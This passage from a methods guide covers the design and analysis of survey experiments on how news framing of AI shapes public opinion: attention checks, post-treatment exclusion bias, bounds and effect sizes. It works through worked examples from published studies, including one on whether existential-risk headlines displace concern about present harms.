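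For AI's environmental impact, the list of topics might include data centres' water use, weather forecasting, chip factories and the control of power grids, with a favourable and a hostile text on each. Because both slants would cover the same topics, different reactions to buildings and chatbots could no longer be mistaken for an effect of slant. The list is difficult to compile because nobody has a complete register of AI news, and a sample represents only the list it was drawn from.

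Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, doubts that experiments need large numbers of texts. Researchers rarely sample texts at random, so he thinks they should worry less about generalising to other texts and more about whether the chosen ones have an effect for the proposed reason. Five to ten carefully selected texts are often enough to check this, provided that researchers look at the result for each one.

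His example is an experiment with 20 pairs of vignettes about revealing someone's secret misdeed. On average, people found revealing it more acceptable if the misdeed was intentional (3.20 against 2.55), but nearly half of the pairs did not show the effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to get him help rather than see him punished, which would be a different explanation for the effect. An average over 50 topics could hide a similar flaw. The two approaches are compatible, since a researcher who samples topics can also plot the effect for each.

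According to *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, researchers typically choose texts for psychology experiments unsystematically and do not document how. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new texts as well as new participants. Repeating an experiment on AI news with the same two articles would test only the effects of those two articles.

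### What to decide in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan of the experiment before collecting the data. It matters because small choices can decide whether a result counts as significant. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the hostile text's effect on support for regulation has a p-value of 0.027 with a one-sided test and adjustment for respondents' traits. The p-value rises to 0.053 with a two-sided test, and to 0.103 with a two-sided test and no adjustment. Brodeur and colleagues committed to the one-sided test beforehand, so readers know they didn't choose it to get a p-value below 0.05.

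For a framing experiment, the plan should contain the full texts and explain how the researcher chose them, since it is easy to drop an article that didn't produce the expected effect. It should state how the computer assigns people, which groups the researcher will compare and which outcomes are primary. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The plan should also fix the sample size, because a researcher who tests the data after every 100 respondents and stops at the first significant result will find a nonexistent effect about 19% of the time by the time 1,000 people have answered. It should also list the rules for excluding respondents, the traits to adjust for, how articles enter the model and any subgroups the researcher will analyze.

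When researchers need to change their plan, EGAP's *10 Things on Your Checklist for Analyzing an Experiment*, a guide from a network of researchers who study governance and politics, advises filing an amendment, preferably before the data arrive. Brodeur and colleagues changed theirs afterwards, adding two traits to the adjustment that they had accidentally left out and relaxing a rule for excluding inattentive respondents because the texts had affected who failed it. They also published the results under the original plan. In those results, the effects on beliefs about AI and the environment held up, but the hostile text's effects on support for subsidies and on expectations for people's own life and work were no longer significant.

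## Attention checks and manipulation checks

Some respondents skip the AI article they are assigned and scroll straight to the questions because they want their payment. Researchers therefore use *attention checks*, which test whether respondents are reading carefully, and *manipulation checks*, which test whether they noticed or understood what the researcher meant to vary. The answers to these checks help explain a result, particularly when two articles seem to have had the same effect. But using the checks to decide which respondents to keep in the analysis can distort the result.

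### Five kinds of check

In the example of the two invented articles about a city that uses AI to check housing benefit claims, the researcher could check her respondents in five ways.

| Check | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | "To show that you are reading, please select 'Agree'" | People know the trick from other surveys and pass without reading the article |
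| Factual question about the vignette | "How many claims did the system wrongly reject?" | Careful readers forget the number, and careless ones guess it |
| Rating of tone | "How negative or positive was this article?" (1 to 6) | The rating also depends on the reader's own opinion of AI |
| Reading time | A hidden timer on the article page | Someone who leaves the page open to make tea looks like a careful reader |
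| Practice vignette | Questions about a short text on another subject, which everyone reads before the experiment | Someone reads the practice text carefully and skims the real one |

Instructed-response items measure attention to the survey in general. Philipp Brauner, Felix Glawe and Martina Ziefle placed three at different points in the survey for their 2026 experiment on news about factory robots, *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*. One read "Attention check: Please select 'Agree'". AI programs can also pass such items, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the respondent is a person.

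Factual questions show whether people took in the article itself. Hou and colleagues gave people a nine-question reading test after each article about AI and kept only those who got at least seven right. The number of careful readers excluded by such a test depends heavily on its difficulty. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each question right will miss the threshold about 5% of the time. If a slightly harder text lowers that chance to 85%, she will miss it 14% of the time, even though she read just as carefully.

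Any cut-off for a timer is somewhat arbitrary. The 30-second minimum in the mock-article experiment of 2024 caught only people who could not have read the article properly, since finishing it in that time would mean reading 852 words a minute. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle timed the whole survey and removed people who took less than half the median time of 16.8 minutes.

The practice vignette is the newest of the five. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023) proposed it as the "mock vignette" in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*. One of their passages, a paragraph written like a magazine article, reports that scientific societies oppose a rumoured plan to make all federally funded research immediately free to read. Respondents then answer three questions without being able to go back. They pick the passage's topic, what it reported about the rumoured plan (lawmakers would not comment), and how long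 publishers may currently withhold such research (one year). Everyone reads the same passage, which avoids partisan or upsetting content so that it doesn't shift opinions by itself.

### How far the checks agree

In the summer of 2011, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances repeated Nelson and colleagues' experiment on news about a Ku Klux Klan rally and added four instructed-response checks (*Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, 2014). These looked like ordinary questions about favourite colours, current feelings, favourite websites and interest in politics, but the instructions told people which answers to select. For example, everyone had to choose both red and green as their favourite colours. One check came before the article and three after it, in random order.

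In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) report pass rates of 69% for the website question, 73% for political interest, and 81% each for colours and feelings. The correlations between pairs of checks ranged from 0.41 to 0.47.

If every check perfectly measured the same fixed trait, the same people would pass all four, so the pass rates would be equal and the correlations would be 1. The colour and feelings checks do have equal pass rates, but their correlation is only 0.44. These figures imply that about 72% of people passed both, 10% failed both and 17% passed just one. A researcher who used only the colour check would have called everyone who failed it inattentive, although nearly half of them (45%) passed the feelings check.

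Some of this disagreement is measurement error. An inattentive person can guess the right answer, and an attentive one can misread an instruction or click in the wrong place. Attention also varies, so a person may read one page carefully and skip the next. A single check is therefore a poor guide to whether someone read the article. Berinsky and colleagues recommend using several, and a later paper, *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys*, reports that two multiple-choice questions and two grid questions (tables in which people rate several items on one scale) work well.

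Adding up the checks doesn't fully solve the problem. In the 2014 study, the article's slant had a weaker effect on people who passed none or one of the four checks than on those who passed all of them. This difference would be expected if inattentive people missed the message, but it could also partly reflect age or education. Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2019), who also used instructed-response items, found inattention more common among young and less educated respondents.

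### How dropping people creates an effect

Researchers often remove everyone who fails a check. If the check comes after the article, this is *post-treatment exclusion*, and it can produce a difference between groups even when the article has changed nobody's mind.

Suppose that 200 people read each of two articles. In both groups, 100 people are worried about AI and answer 6 on a question about its risks, and 100 are calm and answer 4. They would give these answers whatever they had read, so both groups average 5 and the true effect is zero. After one article, however, 40% of the worried readers fail the check, perhaps because the article upset them and they stopped reading. The researcher drops these 40 people, and the average of the remaining 160 is

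(60 × 6 + 100 × 4) / 160 = 4.75

Nobody in the other group fails, so its average is still 5. The researcher reports that the article lowered concern about AI by 0.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.05. The standard deviation is about 1, so d is also about 0.25, larger than the 0.17 that Bingaman and colleagues reported for their two sentences about AI. Adding respondents would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

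Excluding participants who fail a check after reading the article can undo the balance that random assignment created between the groups. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2018) that scholars often distort their estimates in this way without realising it. Keeping everyone but adjusting statistically for the result of the check can cause the same bias, because the article may have influenced that result.

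Comparing exclusion rates doesn't settle whether a result is biased. Suppose two groups each read a different article, and in each group half the readers are worried and score 6 while half are calm and score 4, so both groups average 5. If 40% of the worried readers fail the check after one article and 40% of the calm readers fail after the other, both groups lose 20% of their members. Their averages become 4.75 and 5.25, a false effect of 0.5 points. If instead 40% of all readers fail after only one of the articles, regardless of their opinions, the exclusion rates are very different but both averages stay at 5. Unequal rates are still a warning sign because they suggest that the text influenced who passed.

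Hou and colleagues' exclusion rates differed between groups. Each group began with 200 people, except the group that read warnings about AI, which began with 100.

| Text | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | 12.5% |
| Language models, mechanical wording | 19% |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 4.5% |
| Recommendation systems, mechanical wording | 5% |
| Warnings about AI | 3% |

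The gap between the two technologies is far too large to be due to chance, so the articles about language models, or the questions about them, were probably harder. This is less of a problem because the main comparison is between two wordings about the same technology. For language models, the gap between the two wordings is 6.5 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

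These figures don't show that the results are biased. The before-and-after design gives some protection against bias because the analysis compares changes in people's answers. In the invented example, everyone's change would be zero, so dropping anyone could not create an effect. The exclusions would matter only if the people who failed the reading test changed their answers by a different amount from the rest. Since all 900 people completed both surveys, repeating the analysis with everyone would show how much the exclusions affected the results.

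### Keeping everyone, or checking first

The simplest response is to keep everyone in the analysis and report the pass rates separately. The comparison then estimates the effect of being assigned an article, called the *intention-to-treat effect*. Inattentive people dilute this effect. If 75% of people read the article and it has an effect of 0.20 on them but none on the rest, the average effect is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting 0.15 takes about 697 people per group, compared with 392 for 0.20.

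Whether this dilution is a flaw depends on the research question. Many people skim the news, so an average that includes skimmers may be closer to the effect of a published story. That average is less suitable for testing a theory about how people respond to a frame they have read.

Researchers can measure attention before respondents read the article, so that the article can't affect the measure. They can then drop inattentive respondents or analyse them separately without making the experimental groups different. Kane and colleagues tested their practice vignettes in replications of published experiments with US adults. In a nationally representative sample, information critical of student loan forgiveness lowered support for the policy by 12 percentage points overall. The estimated effect was about 4 points among people who got none of the three practice questions right and nearly 20 points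 among those who got all three right.

The practice questions also predicted attention to the experiment itself. In a replication of the Klan experiment, people who passed the practice check spent an average of 68 seconds on the free-speech article, compared with 28 seconds for those who failed. In three of their studies, Kane and colleagues left out the practice passage for a random part of the sample, and the treatment effects were similar with and without it.

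The main drawback is that the result now describes a different set of people. Older respondents generally did better on the practice questions, and non-white respondents did worse than white ones, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points. Unlike Alvarez and colleagues, Kane and colleagues found no consistent relationship with education. An effect among attentive people can therefore be valid for them but misleading about the public as a whole.

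Questions before an article can also change how people read it. Someone who has just answered five questions about the dangers of AI may notice dangers in an article that she would otherwise have read as good news. Measuring a trait before the article risks this *priming*, while measuring it afterwards risks the bias from the example above. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Asking the questions a few days earlier may not prevent priming, since some studies have found effects that last for weeks. A practice text about scientific publishing is less likely to cause priming than questions about AI, because it gives people little reason to think about AI.

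### Bounds and instrumental variables

Sometimes the only check came after the article. Researchers can then calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data. A common method assumes that anyone who passes after the harder article would also have passed after the easier one. In the invented example, 80% of readers passed after one article and 100% after the other. The researcher wants to compare the people who would pass either way. They make up 80% of the second group, but she doesn't know which 80%, so she tries both extremes:

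- without the 40 highest answers, the second group averages (60 × 6 + 100 × 4) / 160 = 4.75
- without the 40 lowest answers, it averages (100 × 6 + 60 × 4) / 160 = 5.25

The first group's average is 4.75, so the effect lies between −0.5 and 0. This range includes the true value of zero, which the researcher would have ruled out by dropping respondents who failed the check.

The same method shows how much the exclusions could matter in the experiment by Hou and colleagues. To match the two groups that read about language models, a researcher would remove 13 of the 175 people left in the humanlike group. If the changes in their answers follow a bell curve, removing the 13 highest or the 13 lowest would move the group's average by about 0.15 standard deviations. The measured difference could be off by up to that much in either direction, in addition to any error from chance. For recommendation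 systems, the researcher would remove only one person, so the range would be tiny. These are worst cases, and the real error from the exclusions may well be zero.

Bounds are honest but often wide. An *instrumental variable* analysis gives a single number instead. It uses random assignment as the "instrument", meaning something that changes whether people take in the message but affects their answers in no other way. When the control group reads no message, the calculation is

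effect on people who took in the message = effect of assignment / share who took it in

If an article lowers the average answer by 0.3 points and 75% of its readers pass the check, the estimated effect on those who passed is 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 points. This is correct only if the article had no influence on the readers who failed. A reader who forgets that the system wrongly rejected 320 claims may still remember that it made mistakes, and her opinion of AI may have changed. The researcher then divides by too small a share and overstates the effect.

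### Using three imperfect checks

Nakamura and Imai's method, published in November 2026, also divides the effect of assignment by a share, but it doesn't assume that any check is correct. It uses the pattern of passes and failures on three checks to estimate how many people were engaged, meaning that they paid attention or took in the message.

Researchers need three checks because two provide fewer independent figures than there are unknowns. Each check has two unknown pass rates, one for engaged people and one for everyone else, and the share of engaged people is also unknown. Two checks therefore involve five unknowns but provide only three independent figures (the shares of people who pass both checks, only the first and only the second). With three checks there are seven unknowns, and the eight possible combinations of pass and fail provide seven independent figures, so the researcher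 can solve for the unknowns.

Besides random assignment, the method relies on four assumptions:

- Among people who read the treatment text and have the same background traits, the results of the three checks are related only through engagement. Three questions that all require a good memory for numbers would violate this.
- Engaged people are more likely than others to pass each check. Researchers can test this if the first assumption holds, because every pair of checks should then be positively correlated.
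- The treatment has no effect, on average, on people who would not be engaged with either version.
- Nobody would be engaged with the comparison text but not with the treatment text. This is automatically true if attention is a fixed trait, or if the comparison group has no message to take in.

The fourth assumption is doubtful for manipulation checks in the usual experiment on AI news, where one group reads a favourable article and the other a hostile one. An AI enthusiast might read a favourable article closely but skim a hostile one, and someone worried about AI might do the opposite.

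The third assumption may fail too. In one of Kane and colleagues' studies, with 5,644 people, the estimated treatment effect was 0.76 standard deviations among those who got all three practice questions right, but still 0.28 among those who got none right. This suggests that people who look inattentive can pick up part of a message, though it isn't conclusive, because some of the second group may have read the experimental text carefully despite failing the practice questions.

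Nakamura and Imai first reanalysed the Klan experiment by Berinsky and colleagues, using data from 376 people. They estimated how much an article that stressed public safety, rather than free speech, reduced the share of people who would allow a Klan rally.

| Whose effect | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −35.9 | −45.1 to −26.7 |
| People who passed the check just before the article | −41.1 | −52.5 to −29.6 |
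| People who passed all four checks | −39.7 | −52.4 to −27.0 |
| Attentive people, by the new method | −47.9 | −61.6 to −34.2 |

The last estimate is larger than the first by construction. The method relies on the assumption that the treatment has no average effect on inattentive people, so the whole effect is attributed to attentive people, who make up an estimated 75% or so of the sample (35.9 / 47.9). The larger number is therefore not independent evidence that attention strengthens the effect.

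The third row gives a rough test of that assumption. The pass rates and correlations fit reasonably well if attentive people pass each check 92% of the time and inattentive people 27% of the time. If the errors are independent, an inattentive person would then pass all four checks only about once in 180 times, so nearly everyone who passed all four was attentive. Their effect should be close to −47.9, but it was −39.7. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. It could also arise because inattentive readers took in some of the article, in which case −47.9 is too large.

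The second reanalysis concerns an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues with 4,907 Americans in late 2018. Half read ten tips from Facebook on spotting false news, and everyone then rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 4. Three questions tested whether people had understood the tips. About 82% of those who read the tips got each question right on the first attempt, but only 66% got all three right.

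Nakamura and Imai estimate that 84% had in fact taken in the advice. This is plausible if people who understood it had a 92% chance of answering each question correctly. They would then get all three right only 0.92³ = 78% of the time, so requiring three correct answers is too strict. Among people who took in the advice, the tips lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.233 points and of true ones by 0.059, and improved people's ability to tell them apart by 0.169 points. An instrumental variable analysis that counts only the 66% who answered all three questions correctly as having understood would put that improvement at roughly 0.22.

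In one experiment, the new method gave a larger effect than the usual analysis of people who passed the checks, and in the other it gave a smaller effect than the instrumental variable analysis. It performed well in simulations, but Nakamura and Imai generated the simulated data to satisfy their assumptions. Researchers planning an experiment on AI news can make the first assumption more plausible by using three different kinds of check, such as a factual question, an instructed response and a practice vignette.

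### Noticing a frame and being moved by it

People can read an article attentively without being persuaded by it. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle measured attention and persuasion separately in the robot experiment. About 1,150 working-age people in Germany rated either a favourable or a hostile article on eight scales, then gave their opinions of factory robots that work alongside people.

Readers easily noticed the frame. The two groups' ratings of the articles differed most on the scales from "negative" to "positive" (a reported difference of 69%) and from "frightening" to "reassuring" (59%). Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle summarise all eight ratings with Pillai's trace (V), which for two groups is the share of variation that the frame explains in the combination of answers that best separates the groups. V was 0.383 for the ratings of the articles but only 0.050 for opinions of robots.

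On scales from 0 to 100, the average opinions were as follows, with d calculated from the published means and standard deviations:

| Opinion of the robots | Hostile article | Favourable article | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 61.4 | 0.31 |
| Benefits | 62.8 | 64.8 | 0.11 |
| Overall value | 56.8 | 60.0 | 0.16 |

The paper labels the first row "perceived risks", but its list of questions shows that a higher score means more confidence in the robots' safety. Readers of the hostile articles therefore saw more risk, slightly fewer benefits and less value. All three differences are statistically significant, although the degrees of freedom, which reflect sample size, imply that the tests included only about 957 of the participants.

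The effect on perceived risk also depended on the subject of the article, while the effects on benefits and value did not. In one pair of articles, one stated that robots could reduce severe injuries by 30% and the other that they could increase them by 30%. Readers who then rated the robots' safety may simply have repeated what they had just read.

Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle had predicted this strong effect on ratings of the articles and weak effect on opinions. If a manipulation check succeeds, a small effect can't be explained by readers missing the difference between the texts. If the check fails, a null result provides little evidence about whether the intended difference would matter to people who noticed it. The check failed in Khatiwada and colleagues' study, where readers rated balanced and one-sided articles as equally one-sided.

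Tone ratings are a particularly poor basis for excluding participants. Someone who likes robots may find a hostile article fairly mild, or even take it as a sign of progress. If the researcher drops everyone who did not rate the hostile article as negative, she removes robot enthusiasts from the group that read it but keeps them in the comparison group. The hostile article will then seem to have lowered opinions of robots even if it had no effect.

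The position of the check also matters. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle asked people to rate the article before giving their opinions of robots, and someone who has just called an article frightening may feel she ought to report more concern. Kane and colleagues asked their factual questions about the experimental text after measuring the main outcome, so the questions could not influence it. By then, however, some people may have forgotten details they noticed while reading.

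## Measuring reactions and the size of the effects found

After people read an article about AI, the questions researchers ask them strongly influence how big the article's effect looks, because a story can change what readers believe without changing what they want or do.

### Six kinds of reaction

Someone who reads that an AI system leaked patient records may feel uneasy (emotion), think further leaks are more likely (perceived risk), have less confidence in hospital AI (trust), want stricter rules (policy support), plan to stop asking chatbots about their health (intention), or actually stop (observed behaviour). These categories can still be too broad. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of a survey of 1,099 US adults, separates trust in AI technologies from trust in governments and AI companies to control those technologies. A leak story could lower trust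 in the companies without changing trust in governments.

Brodeur and colleagues asked the same people about beliefs, policies and plans after a short text on AI and the environment, so their experiment shows how much the outcome matters. Their published results include standard errors (SE) and group sizes, from which d can be recovered:

d ≈ (estimate / SE) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For the hostile text's effect on beliefs about the environment, the formula gives (−27.4 / 3.55) × √(1/859 + 1/426) = −0.46. The other values below come from the same formula, using results not adjusted for respondents' traits.

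| Outcome | Favourable text, d | Hostile text, d |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| AI is good for humanity | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Preference for an AI-enabled thermostat | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Plans to use chatbots more | 0.02 | −0.19 |

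With groups of this size, values closer to zero than about 0.12 could easily be due to chance.

Effects are largest on the question the texts themselves answered and smaller on less directly related outcomes, such as support for regulation. Suppose an article raises perceived risk by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived risk raises support for regulation by 0.3 standard deviations. If the article works only through perceived risk, its effect on support is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting the effect on perceived risk takes about 98 people per group, and detecting the effect on support takes about 1,090. An experiment with 300 people per group would probably detect the first effect but miss the second.

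Policy support also depends on beliefs that the article may not mention. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people's support for legal regulation depends largely on whether they think existing policy is adequate. An article may therefore make readers more worried about AI without making them want new laws, if they believe the law already deals with the problem.

Readers' plans can depend on details of the text. Only the hostile text mentioned ChatGPT, which may be why only that text changed plans to use chatbots. Yet the favourable text about buildings made people without a paid chatbot subscription more willing to buy one (d = 0.16). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people treat different AI technologies as one category. That doesn't explain why the same text left planned use unchanged, and with so many outcomes tested, the subscription result (p = 0.02) may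 be due to chance.

A text can also change how much a belief counts, which is what Druckman means by framing. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle looked for this in their experiment on factory robots. They predicted each person's overall opinion of the robots from her ratings of their safety and benefits. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were

- hostile articles: opinion = −0.09 + 0.69 × safety + 0.63 × benefits − 0.32 × safety × benefits
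- favourable articles: opinion = −0.01 + 0.52 × safety + 0.45 × benefits + 0.01 × safety × benefits

Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle conclude that beliefs about safety and benefits both counted for more after the hostile articles, but the safety weight of 0.69 applies only to someone who sees no benefits at all. (The paper prints the safety coefficients with a minus sign, but only a plus sign reproduces the published averages.) For a reader with average views of the benefits, the safety weight is 0.69 − 0.32 × 0.63 ≈ 0.49 after a hostile article and about 0.52 after a favourable one. The weight of benefits for a typical reader is about 0.45 in both cases. The articles therefore seem to have changed opinions mainly by changing beliefs, which Druckman calls persuasion.

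Observed behaviour is the outcome these experiments measure least often. A survey can record behaviour, for example by letting people sign a real petition or donate part of their payment, but most researchers ask about intentions instead because those answers are cheaper to collect.

### Wording and middle options

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025, 48.6% of US adults called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% called it that risky for the average American. If an experimenter asks about "risk" without saying to whom, each respondent has to decide whose risk to rate.

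Roser (2026) compared five recent US surveys in the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the ratio was nearly six to one in Pew's and less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

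Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. If that were the only difference between Pew and Quinnipiac, about 25 of the 37 points in Pew's middle group would have gone to the positive side and only three to the negative. That is possible, but the questions also differed in content, since someone can be more concerned than excited about a technology that she expects to do more good than harm. Quinnipiac also interviewed people by telephone, while Pew used an online panel.

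Answer options also affect how large an experimental effect looks. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and a hostile article makes everyone more negative by 0.2 standard deviations. With Pew's options, the share who are more concerned than excited would rise from 52% to 60%, while the share who are more excited would fall from 9% to 6%. A researcher could truthfully report a change of eight points or of three. Comparing average answers on a scale avoids this choice.

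*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI will affect people personally and offers seven answers. The fourth is "Rather little affected", so an average of 4 is not neutral. The survey also separates rules meant to protect people from rules meant to promote innovation. A question about "regulating AI" that doesn't specify the rules' purpose may combine support for both.

Asking several questions about the same opinion reduces random error. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle asked three questions per opinion, and their safety scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72. Alpha measures reliability by estimating the share of variation in the score that is not random error. If the three questions are equally reliable, one alone would have a reliability of 0.72 / (3 − 2 × 0.72) = 0.46. The effect of d = 0.31 on the scale would shrink to about 0.31 × √(0.46 / 0.72) ≈ 0.25 on a single question,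 and detecting it would take about 255 people per group instead of 163.

### Asking before and after

Researchers can ask for opinions only after the article, or both before and after it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers, ρ the correlation between a person's two answers, and n the number of people in each of two groups. The variance of the estimated effect is

- 2σ²/n for answers given afterwards
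- 4σ²(1 − ρ)/n for the difference between the groups' average changes
- 2σ²(1 − ρ²)/n for answers given afterwards, adjusted for those given before

If the correlation (ρ) between people's answers before and after reading the vignette is 0.8, subtracting the first answer from the second cuts the variance of the estimated effect by 60%, and adjusting for the first answer statistically cuts it by 64%. With adjustment, 360 people give the same precision as 1,000 who answer only once. If ρ is 0.3, subtraction increases the variance by 40% because it adds more noise than it removes, while adjustment still reduces it by 9%.

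Hou and colleagues asked different questions in the two surveys about responsibility for harm, loss of control and safety testing. Answers to different questions usually correlate less strongly than answers to the same question. If the correlation was below 0.5 for any of these topics, they would have got a more precise result by ignoring the first survey.

When a survey asks the same question before and after an article, people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. If the article would raise concern by 0.3 points, but a third of its readers repeat their earlier answer, the measured effect is only 0.2. A researcher can check for this by leaving out the first question for a random half of the sample and comparing the effects in the two halves. Asking the first question several days earlier also helps, although some people will not return.

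Measuring opinions before and after exposure improves precision, but a study still needs a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restrictions rose from 50% to 70%. The event may well have persuaded people, but they had chosen to attend, they all heard the same speakers, and by the end they knew which answer the speakers would welcome. Zhang (2026) combined both methods in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, randomly assigning 635 Chinese adults to texts that varied the visibility of AI's risks and the source of the information, and measuring their trust in AI before and after.

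### Demand effects

A *demand effect* occurs when respondents guess what the researcher expects and change their answers to match. Someone who has just read 400 words on the dangers of AI can easily guess that the researcher expects her to be more worried.

Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested how common this is in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019). They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants in all and told a random part of the sample what the researchers expected to find. If people want to help, the treatment effect should be larger among those who know the hypothesis:

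sensitivity to demand = effect among people told the hypothesis − effect among people not told

Knowing the hypothesis did not change the effects. Even offering people money for answers that matched it failed to produce demand effects consistently.

The first result alone would be less convincing, because people who had already guessed the hypothesis would learn nothing from being told it. The payments help answer this objection because they gave people a strong reason to act on what they knew. Still, the five experiments were not about AI news, and people may guess the purpose of a one-sided article more easily than that of a subtle vignette. An experimenter could repeat the test with AI articles, telling one random group that the article should increase concern and another that it should reduce concern. If the two groups give similar answers, demand is unlikely to explain much.

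The pattern of results can also indicate whether respondents were trying to please the researchers. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the hostile text lowered planned use of chatbots but had no detectable effect on preferences for AI-enabled appliances. Respondents trying to please would probably have changed both answers.

### Many outcomes, and effects that are not there

When an experiment has many outcomes, the simplest protection against false positives is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A less strict method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values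 as significant.

Suppose five outcomes have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30. Four are significant without correction, three with the Benjamini–Hochberg method (whose limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05) and only one with Bonferroni.

Corrections for multiple comparisons protect only against chance findings. Hou and colleagues had 13 outcomes, so their Bonferroni limit was 0.05 / 13 = 0.0038. They write that only two changes met it, the falls in confidence in safety testing and in ratings of AI's impact on society among people who read warnings. But their table also shows p < 0.001 for the falls in fear of losing control in the four groups that read no warnings. The second survey's more extreme questions probably caused those falls.

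A non-significant result doesn't show that a text has no effect. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read either one of three texts warning about technology or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Those who read the warnings showed a slight trend towards concern, but it was too weak to support a conclusion either way.

To show that an effect is absent or negligible, a researcher can use an *equivalence test*. She first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, Δ. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ, she concludes that any effect is smaller than that. (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.) If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires about

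n = 17.1 / Δ² per group

or 428 people for Δ = 0.2 and 1,710 for Δ = 0.1, with Δ in standard deviations.

An equivalence test requires researchers to decide how large an effect must be to matter, but unlike a Bayes factor, it requires no assumption about how large effects tend to be. Researchers can apply both to the same data. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, ratings of AI's impact on society differed by about 0.025 points on a five-point scale between the two wordings. The Bayes factor suggests that this difference has a standard error of about 0.06, which gives a 90% interval from about −0.07 to 0.12 points. The data therefore rule out an effect of 0.15 points but not one of 0.10.

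### Does one worry displace another?

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction from AI distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 US participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 each from the US and the UK in May, and the third 4,800 from the US in June.

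Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar across groups. If worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms, people who read the headlines about existential risks should rate present harms lower than the control group does.

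The answer could depend on what "worry" means, so the experiments separated three judgments. *Capability* was whether AI will or could cause a harm, *likelihood* was whether the harm will happen within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be. The first experiment asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions in the second experiment and asked all three in the third.

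The existential headlines had these effects:

| Judgment | Experiment and scale | Effect in points | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | < 0.005 | < 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | < 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | < 0.005 | < 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
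| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | < 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-values account for the large number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if the headlines had no effect, chance alone would make about three or four of the results statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

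The headlines raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe. Nine of the ten effects are positive, so worry about one kind of harm seems more likely to spread to the other than to displace it. Any displacement in the third experiment was very small, which is a stronger conclusion than "no significant fall". That experiment's p-values imply standard errors of 0.13 to 0.15 on the ten-point scales, so the lower ends of the 90% intervals for immediate harm are about −0.07 for capability, −0.14 for likelihood and −0.13 for impact.

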